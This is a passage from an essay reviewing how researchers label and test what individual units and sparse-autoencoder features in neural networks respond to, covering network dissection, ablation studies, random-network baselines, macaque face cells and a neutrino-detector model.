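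On average, the best label for 25% of units was one the language model had proposed during this process, and in one network it was 44%. A fixed list of words would have missed these labels. A unit may therefore seem to match no concept only because the list lacks the right word.

For one unit, the search began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", moved to "weightlifting", and ended with a broader label, "table-based exercise", which scored lower. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the broader label captures the unit's wider meaning, but it could also be an awkward name for two separate things, tables and exercise. The average activation cannot show which interpretation is right, because it is highest for the label that produces the strongest responses, often a narrow one. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search may explore only one of the patterns in a polysemantic unit.

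The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Pictures made from LINE's labels activated the unit more than control pictures did about 95% of the time. But when the researchers used a separate model to judge how well ordinary photographs fitted each label, its judgements had an average correlation of only about 0.05 with the unit's activations. This was still the highest of the four methods compared, and the judging model may have been inaccurate. Even so, a label whose pictures reliably activate a unit may predict little about the unit's responses to ordinary photographs.

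Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited photographs to remove the object named in a label. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the matching units' activations almost to zero. This shows that the object caused the response in that photograph, but the unit may also respond to other things. For example, removing a wheel would have the same effect on a filter that also responded to legs and paws for unrelated reasons.

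### Units that respond to something missing

Top-activating examples can also hide part of what a unit detects. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studied units that encode the absence of a concept, which it defines to mean that adding the concept to a picture lowers the unit's activation.

When a unit has a negative weight on a feature, its top examples may not reveal that the feature matters. Suppose a filter has a weight of +1 on a map of rounded outlines and −1 on a map of eyes. A wheel, a paw and a bent knee each have an outline value of 4 and no eyes, so each gives an activation of 4. A face has a value of 4 on both maps, so it gives 0. The filter's top examples would be an odd collection of wheels, paws and knees. Someone might suggest "rounded outline" and then reject it because the filter doesn't respond to faces. The correct description is "rounded outline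 without eyes", but a person who had seen only the top examples would be unlikely to think of eyes.

To find out whether trained networks contain such units, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, an image network from 2014, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the unit least. Most of this drop therefore came from what the patch contained and not from the pasting itself. The effect was also clear in a ResNet but weaker in a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

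Some of these units seem to help separate similar classes. One responded to features of Border Collies and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The examples that activate it most would suggest that it only detects Border Collies.

Researchers can learn more about what a unit responds to by looking at its least-activating examples as well as its most-activating ones. They have to use the values from before ReLU, because after ReLU an input that suppresses the unit looks the same as one that has no effect. Recordings from macaques support this approach. Karantzas and colleagues found that a neuron's least-activating pictures resembled one another about as closely as its most-activating pictures did, provided that the neuron was active enough at rest.

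### Why a high score does not separate a list from a pattern

An invented example shows how far scoring can help with the filter for wheels, legs and paws. Suppose researchers test it on patches from photographs of cars, cows and cats, and it fires on 100 of them, meaning that its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. They compare three descriptions using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × patches that fit and fire / (patches that fit + patches that fire)

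For "wheel", this is 2 × 40 / (50 + 100), or 0.53.

| Description | Patches that fit | Of these, patches that fire | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Wheel | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Wheel, leg or paw | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Where the object meets the ground | 105 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

"Wheel" has higher precision than the list, so it might score better in a closed-loop test even though it misses 60 of the 100 patches that make the unit fire. F1 accounts for these misses. The description based on contact with the ground has a higher F1 than the list because it leaves out raised paws and includes some patches that the list misses.

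The score of 0.93 still doesn't show that the filter detects a single pattern, because someone can improve the list by studying its mistakes. They might replace "leg" with "hoof", exclude raised paws and add "the shadow under a bumper". If the new list fits 104 patches and the filter fires on 97 of them, the list's F1 score is 0.95. That is higher than the ground-contact description's score, although the items on the list may have nothing in common. The list might still score higher on new photographs of cars, cows and cats, because it may describe those three classes very well.

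New classes of object are a better test because they show which description generalizes. Suppose the researchers show bottles, flowerpots and table lamps to the filter, and it fires on 60 patches. None of those patches contains anything on the list, so the list's F1 score is 0. The ground-contact description fits 66 patches, and the filter fires on 54 of them, which gives the description a score of 0.86.

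The ground-contact description could also fail this test. If the filter fires on only 12 patches from the new classes, and only 3 of them are among the 66 where an object meets the ground, the description scores 0.08. That would mean it had only summarized where wheels, legs and paws usually appear. The mixture explanation would become more likely, though the filter could still be responding to a different shared pattern.

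### A test plan for the wheel, leg and paw filter

Nobody has published the filter's number, so anyone testing it would first have to run the network on images of cars, cows and cats and look for a filter with the same three labels. They could instead test a similar filter in another network, but the results would apply only to that filter.

The next step is to sample the filter's full range of activations. Researchers could divide the range into ten equal parts, draw the same number of patches from each, and add patches whose values were negative before ReLU. They should then weight the results by how common each activation level is, so that strong responses do not distort the scores. If wheels reach an activation of 10 but paws never exceed 2, the filter mainly detects wheels, and the label "paw" probably comes from the annotation method. The patches with negative values might contain something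 that suppresses the filter.

Several people could use these patches to write competing descriptions, including lists. They should use only some of the classes and keep the others for the test. It helps to write down in advance where the unit should respond according to each description, because unexpected results are easy to explain away afterwards. Repeating the test at several thresholds would show whether the winning description depends on the choice of threshold.

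Wheels and roads nearly always occur together in photographs, so the researchers also need images that separate them. They could show a wheel and a plain box, each once standing on a road and once hanging in front of a wall. If both objects give an activation of about 4 on the road and less than 1 when hanging, the filter responds to contact with the ground. If the wheel gives 4 in both positions and the box gives almost nothing, the filter detects wheels. If the wheel gives 4 on the road and 2 when hanging, both the wheel and its contact with the ground contribute.

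The filter's weights can show which fourth-layer maps produce each response. Before ReLU, the activation is a sum, and each map contributes its values multiplied by the filter's weights. The researchers can compare these contributions for wheels, legs and paws. If the same few maps supply most of the activation in all three cases, the researchers next need to find out what those maps respond to. If the maps differ, a mixture is more likely, but the difference would not prove it, as with the left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads.

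The researchers could test whether the responses matter to the network by ablating the filter and measuring the change in the scores for cars, cows, cats and the new classes. A large drop for cars and none for cats would suggest that the network makes little use of the filter's response to paws. Ablation would not reveal whether the filter detects one pattern or three.

Finally, researchers should have people sort new examples without using words. Each participant would see a mix of wheels, legs and paws that activate the filter, then choose which of two new patches also activates it. Both patches would come from the same kind of object, in a class not shown before, so that participants could not choose by matching objects. They might be the base and the neck of a bottle, for example. Afterwards, participants could describe how they chose, and other people could try the task using only those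 descriptions. This extends Laina and colleagues' learnability test to a case where remembering a list of object parts does not help.

If people cannot do the task, the researchers could train a separate network to predict the filter's responses to wheels and legs, then test it on paws and the new classes. Success would suggest that the responses share something people in the experiment did not see.

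| Outcome | What it would mean |
|:---|:---|
| Legs and paws activate the filter only weakly | It mainly detects wheels, and the other two labels come largely from how the annotators saw the pictures |
| Bottles and flowerpots activate it where they touch the ground | It detects a shared pattern that people can describe |
| A wheel activates it in the air, but a box on the ground does not | Contact with the ground is not the shared pattern |
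| Different fourth-layer maps drive the responses to wheels, legs and paws | A mixture is more likely, but not certain |
| Ablation lowers the score for cars but not for cows or cats | The network may make little use of the other two responses |
| People sort new classes correctly, but their descriptions do not help others | There is a shared pattern that people can learn but have not yet described |
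| People fail, but a separate network predicts the responses to paws and new classes | There may be a shared pattern that people do not perceive |
| Neither people nor the separate network can predict responses to new classes | A mixture is likely, or the training examples were too few |

Labels often fail for ordinary reasons, so a failed label is not evidence that humans cannot name a unit's pattern. Zaigrajew and colleagues' method failed to find "graduation attire" for one unit, partly because the search had started from unrelated class names. In another case, the image generator could not draw the abstract label "weighted axis".

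The case for an unnameable pattern would be strongest if a separate network could repeatedly predict the filter's responses to new kinds of object while people could not, even after practice and with the best descriptions. Researchers would also have to check that the network had not simply learned the same mixture of unrelated patterns from similar training data. One way to check is to remove the suspected pattern from pictures of wheels, legs and paws. If the filter stopped responding to all three, the responses would probably have a common cause, whether or not anyone could name it.

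## What goes wrong when human labels are taken as ground truth

Many tests of what a unit responds to compare its responses with concepts that people have labeled in a dataset. The tests treat these labels as the right answer, or ground truth, so a unit scores well if its responses match them. Researchers can score thousands of units this way without looking at each one. But a unit may score low only because it responds to something nobody labeled, and a unit that scores high can also respond to things the label does not cover.

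### Network dissection

The best-known test of this kind comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They merged several collections of annotated images into one that covers about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. In most of the images, people had outlined each thing pixel by pixel. The method then scores a unit as follows:

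1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above that level. Call this region A.
4. For each concept, compare A with B, the region that people marked.

The score, called intersection over union (IoU), is the measure of overlap that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used for boxes, added up over the whole dataset:

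IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a unit's region covers 100 pixels, wheels cover 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50 / 200, or 0.25. A unit counts as a detector if its score for some concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed 0.04, the unit gets the label of the highest-scoring concept.

This last rule can hide the fact that a filter responds to a mixture of things. Suppose the filter for wheels, legs and paws marks 100 pixels, of which 40 lie on wheels, 30 on legs and 30 on paws. If the dataset has 200 pixels of wheels, 400 of legs and 300 of paws, the scores are 0.15, 0.06 and 0.08. All three scores pass the threshold, but the method would label the filter only as a wheel detector.

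The method can also return only the concepts on its list. Räz relates this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation on a list may be false because the true one is not on it. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from their dataset. They also built the list so that every label matches an English word, and they ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top". A filter that responds to where an object meets the ground could therefore never get the right label.

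People often accepted the labels. Raters saw 15 highlighted image regions per unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the fifth layer of a scene-recognition network, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the labels that people had written for the same units. In the first layer, where units respond to simple patterns, they accepted 37% and 82%. For one fourth-layer unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit pictures of crosswalks, but a reader would expect the unit to respond to window blinds only if it were labeled "horizontal lines".

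### Whether labelled units matter to the network

Freiesleben finds the numbers behind network dissection unimpressive. Even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and the paper gives no reason for its threshold of 0.04. In the network with the most detectors, a ResNet, only a small fraction of units pass, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some concepts match many units, up to 37 for "airplane".

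The threshold is lenient. If A and B are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that they share about 8% of their area. It is still roughly twelve times chance for a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, since a region placed at random would score about 0.003. But the formula also keeps scores low for units that make no mistakes. Region A covers about 0.5% of all positions by design. If sky fills an eighth of the pixels in the dataset, a unit that marks nothing but sky can score at most 0.005 / 0.125, or 0.04, and would just miss the threshold. A unit with a low IoU therefore does not outline the whole concept, but it may still respond only to that concept.

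Freiesleben's more serious objection is that removing labelled units has little effect. By his account, removing one unit lowers accuracy on the affected classes by about 8% on average. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes, and takes this as evidence that the units do not represent the concept.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) reported the ablation results in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but interpreted them very differently. They were responding to an earlier study, which had found that units selective for one class matter no more to overall accuracy than other units do. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that result but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene,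 overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 points. This figure exaggerates the effect because it uses each unit's worst class, and the largest of 365 drops will be partly due to chance. Suppose removing a unit had no systematic effect but changed whether the answer was right for 8% of images, equally often in either direction. With 200 test images per class, accuracy on a class would typically change by 2 points, and the worst of the 365 classes would drop by about 6. Chance could therefore explain some small drops, but hardly a drop of 23 or 50 points.

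Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference. This weakens Freiesleben's inference about the airplane units, because if several units carry the same information, removing each one alone reveals little about the effect of removing them all. But the experiment doesn't settle the matter, since Zhou and colleagues chose units by their effect rather than their label and used a different network. Nobody in this exchange removed the 37 airplane units together and measured the result.

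The labels do seem to indicate what some units are for. When a unit was removed, the classes whose performance dropped most usually matched the images that activated it most strongly. Removing a wheel unit, for example, mainly hurt classes in which wheels are an important part. Across units, however, selectivity for a single class predicted large drops better than a good match with a human concept did.

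A list of the classes affected by removing a unit can be misleading. Removing one unit mostly hurt recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The images that activate this unit most strongly show commercial signs on a white background, which appear on all three. Someone who saw only the class names might conclude that the unit mixes unrelated things.

A rotation experiment gives a separate reason to take labelled units seriously. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in a network's fifth layer with 256 random blends of them, chosen so that later layers could undo the change exactly. The network's abilities stayed the same, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If human concepts were as likely to match a random blend as an original unit, that number should have stayed about the same. Training had therefore aligned many of the listed concepts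 with single units, although nothing in the task required it.

### Features that almost match a letter

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely features match a human concept when the labels contain no errors. They used the first letter of a word, which is not open to disagreement as the edge of a wheel is. They examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, on about 169,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). For each letter, they found the features active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it, and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

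The 26 letters and 36 autoencoders gave 936 pairs of letter and feature. The feature's tokens roughly coincided with the letter's in only 5% of pairs. Most commonly, in 55% of pairs, the feature covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. For example, the feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Choosing the feature with the best F1 score instead gave the same 5%.

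Many of the extra tokens have the letter in second position. Zhang and colleagues describe the features as responding to roughly "the letter near the start", but they could not find an exact description. They tried "starts with the letter", "is among the first two letters", "is among the first three", "contains the letter", and rules written by a language model. Each had a typical F1 score between 0.55 and 0.65 on the whole vocabulary. The features may follow a pattern that is hard to put into words, or they may follow the letter loosely, with errors that have no pattern.

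A common way of testing labels would have hidden the problem. Held-out samples often contain far more active tokens than ordinary text does, so a rule that is too broad has few chances to be wrong. This helps explain why the score of the rule for "b" fell from 0.93 on held-out tokens to 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a rule accepts 93% of those and 1.5% of the rest:

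| Test set | Active tokens accepted | Inactive tokens accepted | F1 |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1,000 active, 1,000 inactive | 930 | 15 | 0.96 |
| All 100,000 tokens | 930 | 1,485 | 0.54 |

The rule makes errors at the same rate in both tests. In the full vocabulary, most of the tokens it accepts are wrong.

Treating a token's first letter as the correct label can also make a feature look faulty. In one autoencoder, the feature for "s" did not activate on 682 tokens that start with "s", and on 306 of them a feature for "st" activated instead. Researchers call this absorption and usually explain it as a narrow concept taking examples from the broader one that contains it. But only 56% of the tokens that activate the "st" feature start with "s" (the others include "estanding" and "RestController"), so the two features overlap and neither contains the other. Nearly all of the 7,067 absorbing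 features the researchers found overlapped with the feature for their letter in the same way, and none lay inside it.

### Groupings that appear when features combine

A feature with a poor label may still be part of a clear pattern. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of features that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance, and examined the tokens that activated both. A language model wrote a rule for each pair's shared tokens, and 37 of the rules had an F1 above 0.7 on new tokens.

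In 14 of the 37 pairs, the shared set was predictable. In one pair, one feature responded to ancient names such as Hadrian and Pompeii, the other to words such as "archaic" and "vintage", and both to words about ancient times. In 16 pairs, the shared set captured only part of what the two features had in common. In the remaining seven, the language model did not identify a link between the two features, but their shared tokens formed a clear group. For example, one feature responded to forms and translations of "add" and the other to verbs for sorting and arranging. Together they picked out verbs that mean add, insert, attach, remove or delete, with an F1 of 0.94.

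Six of the 120 sets had no describable pattern, even though the features in one such pair were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance. Frequent joint activity is therefore poor evidence of a hidden concept. A confident judgement that a grouping makes sense is also poor evidence, because the language model labelled the shared set as capturing what the two features had in common for 38% of the well-described sets and 37% of the others.

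Labels are also easy to produce. In a random sample of single features, 79% got a rule, but only 26% got one that passed a test on new tokens.

### Coffee and coffins

Automatic labels describe what a feature's inputs mean, which can hide simpler patterns in spelling. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked labelled features in Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. One feature in a late layer, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". A feature labelled as about Morocco also responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

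Sorted by meaning, these responses are a mixture of drinks and burials, but the words share the letters "coff", a pattern that is easy to name. Many apparently polysemantic units in GPT-2 likewise respond to word forms. The labelling model had searched for a topic, and coffee appears in text far more often than coffins do.

Other labels failed in different ways. A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to exposure in photography. Another, labelled as references to drinks such as wine and coffee, responded after "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word was "poison", but not to "coffee" alone. A third, labelled as being about climate change, was active on 96.7% of all tokens.

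Ronge and colleagues also found labels that matched how the features behaved. A feature for mentions of coffee in a middle layer responded to "espresso" and to coffee in German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness, lists and phrases like "would have" also behaved as their labels described. The study presents selected examples, so it does not show what share of labels are wrong. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded differently to the same text about coffee, so the wording of a label is no guide to its quality.

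### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A label can be accurate without being evidence of anything a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the copies unable to predict text. A language model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words had activated the feature.

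At the largest model size, 6.9 billion parameters, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained model. The gap was wider in smaller models, which is consistent with earlier work in which such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Random weights scramble the list of numbers that stands for a token, but in the same way every time, so the same token still produces a recognisable pattern. An autoencoder can find this pattern, and "the word 'coffee'" is then a correct label for it. To check that the scores depended on this consistency, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random list at every occurrence, and the scores fell to near chance.

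The scores did not measure one difference between the features of random and trained models. Most features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they track topics or grammar. A good score for a label therefore cannot show that training produced the concept unless the feature is also compared with what the same procedure finds in a random network.

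### Face cells in monkeys

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with labels long before anyone examined the inside of an artificial network. Parts of the macaque's inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects, contain clusters of neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to anything else. Researchers call them face cells and have mostly studied them with pictures of faces. The label fits their strongest responses, but several experiments suggest that it misdescribes what makes them respond.

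In 2020 Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone reported that face cells also respond to where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even when no face is there. Vinken, Livingstone and colleagues (2023) recorded face cells' responses to hundreds of objects that were not faces. These responses predicted how strongly the neurons preferred faces, which should not happen if the neurons responded only to features unique to faces. Artificial networks trained to recognise objects in general captured this relationship better than networks trained on faces.

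In 2024 Sharma, Livingstone and colleagues found that face cells respond to pictures of everyday objects in which people see faces, such as a house with two windows for eyes. However, the responses were not proportional to how face-like people judged the pictures to be. Most of the response came from the parts that stand for eyes, and the parts did not have to form a face, although their arrangement is what matters most to people.

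The timing of the responses supports the other side of the argument. A group led by Doris Tsao reported in 2026 that face cells first use a general code that also applies to other objects and is good for detecting faces. Within about 20 milliseconds, the whole population switches to a code that is specific to faces and good for telling them apart. It did not switch for other objects. If this is right, the brain does handle faces specially, but only after an early stage in which it handles them like other objects.

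Both sets of findings could be true. An experiment that averages a neuron's response over time may mix the two codes, and pictures without a face may never trigger the second one. The dispute is partly about what "face cell" means. The term correctly describes which pictures produce the strongest response, but it is doubtful that the neuron detects what people recognise as a face, at least in its early response. The same neuron may need one description for its early response and another for its later one. A filter in a network like AlexNet doesn't have this problem, because it gives each image region only one activation.

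### When nothing on the list fits

The opposite mistake is to conclude too much from a missing label, either by dismissing the feature as noise or by taking it as a sign of a concept alien to people. A model used in particle physics shows why neither conclusion follows.

IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, records flashes of light produced by neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that summarises each event as 256 numbers. A small final network, the direction head, predicts the direction the neutrino came from using this summary. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on these summaries and compared its features with physical quantities such as brightness, depth in the detector and signs of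 noisy data.

Most of the features matched none of the concepts tested. A label had to pass strict checks. For example, the researchers compared events with similar brightness and numbers of light pulses to make sure that a feature for clean data wasn't just responding to brightness. Only a few features passed, and the best responded to events that were both bright and free of noise.

This well-labelled feature was of almost no use for finding the direction. Removing it changed the average error by 0.03 degrees, about the same as removing an unrelated feature, whereas replacing the whole summary with its average value changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Another feature rose with brightness on average but failed the checks for a brightness label, yet removing it increased the error by 15 degrees for clean, bright events. Raising its value also made the predictions worse, so the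 direction head was not simply using it as a measure of brightness.

The researchers then looked for the direction in the 256-number space that most affects the predicted path. The one they found accounts for 98% of the direction head's sensitivity, summed over all events, and was almost the same on separate data. It did not align with any of the named features, and changing the summary along the most sensitive directions changed the prediction. The network was clearly using something without a name to make its prediction, so treating it as noise would have been a mistake.

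There is also too little evidence to call this direction an alien concept. About two thirds of it lies in the plane of the two directions along which the summaries vary most, so it largely follows the main variation in the summaries. It is also an average over very different events, and it explained almost none of the head's sensitivity for the typical event. It could combine several ordinary quantities or be a physical quantity that the researchers did not test.

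A concept may also be missing from one set of features but present elsewhere in the model. No feature in the final layer passed the checks for depth, but the same method found an almost perfect depth feature in the second layer. No single feature passed for the shape of an event, but a simple classifier using all 256 numbers could partly recover it. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues warn against treating one layer's features as a complete list of what the network represents. The same caution applies to the chess network in which human concepts became hard to read in later layers.

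A feature that ablation shows to be unused for one task may still matter for another. When the researchers trained a second head to estimate the size of the direction error, it relied on the feature for bright, clean events. Removing the feature raised the estimated error by about a third.

### When a label is safe to use

A rough label is good enough for finding examples to look at, because a mistake does little harm. To predict when a unit will respond, researchers need a label that scores well on a test where each kind of input is as common as it is in practice. To say that the unit detects the labelled thing itself, they also have to rule out that it is responding to something that usually appears with that thing.

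Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built a test for this last claim in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used photographs of birds that people had labeled with attributes, such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes that people had labeled with the objects present. For each attribute, they found up to three features that together were active on the right photographs. They allowed several because an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and one for bellies.

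A good match can still be accidental. If most birds with striped bellies in the photographs are sitting in reeds, a feature for reeds will match "striped belly". The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one thing at a time, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. In the everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object. They checked the edited pictures with a classifier and by eye. The score combines two changes:

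score = Δadd − Δrem

Here Δadd is the change in how often the features for the added attribute are active, and Δrem is the same change for the removed attribute. If the features for "spotted" go from active in 10% of pictures to 70%, and those for "plain" go from 80% to 30%, the score is 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1. A feature for reeds would be active as often as before, so it would add nothing to the score.

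The score was close to zero for an untrained autoencoder, and the matching score was also clearly lower. Two measures of whether each feature has a single meaning often did not distinguish trained features from untrained ones, and the untrained autoencoder scored better on a third. Klotz and colleagues also found that accidental matches are more likely with a larger set of features, so they subtracted the matching score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

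The matching and editing scores did not always agree. For one common type of autoencoder trained on the bird photographs, the match with human attributes kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, autoencoders with better matches did not generally respond better to the edits. A label based only on a match with annotated photographs is therefore an unreliable guide to what a feature detects. It is much more reliable if the feature also responds when the named thing is added or removed and everything else stays the same.

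Even then, the label may be incomplete. As with the photographs that Zaigrajew and colleagues edited, researchers need a broad sample of other inputs to see what the label leaves out. To find out whether the network uses the response, they also need to ablate it and measure the effect on the task they care about.

Both scores also become unreliable when the annotations are poor or coarse, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, and a feature that responds to something nobody recorded has no label to test it against. But their way of editing bird pictures suggests how researchers could study such a feature. They gave the image generator the picture to change and a photograph of another bird with the desired attribute. If people can point to examples of a pattern, a generator might be able to add it to new pictures before anyone has named it.
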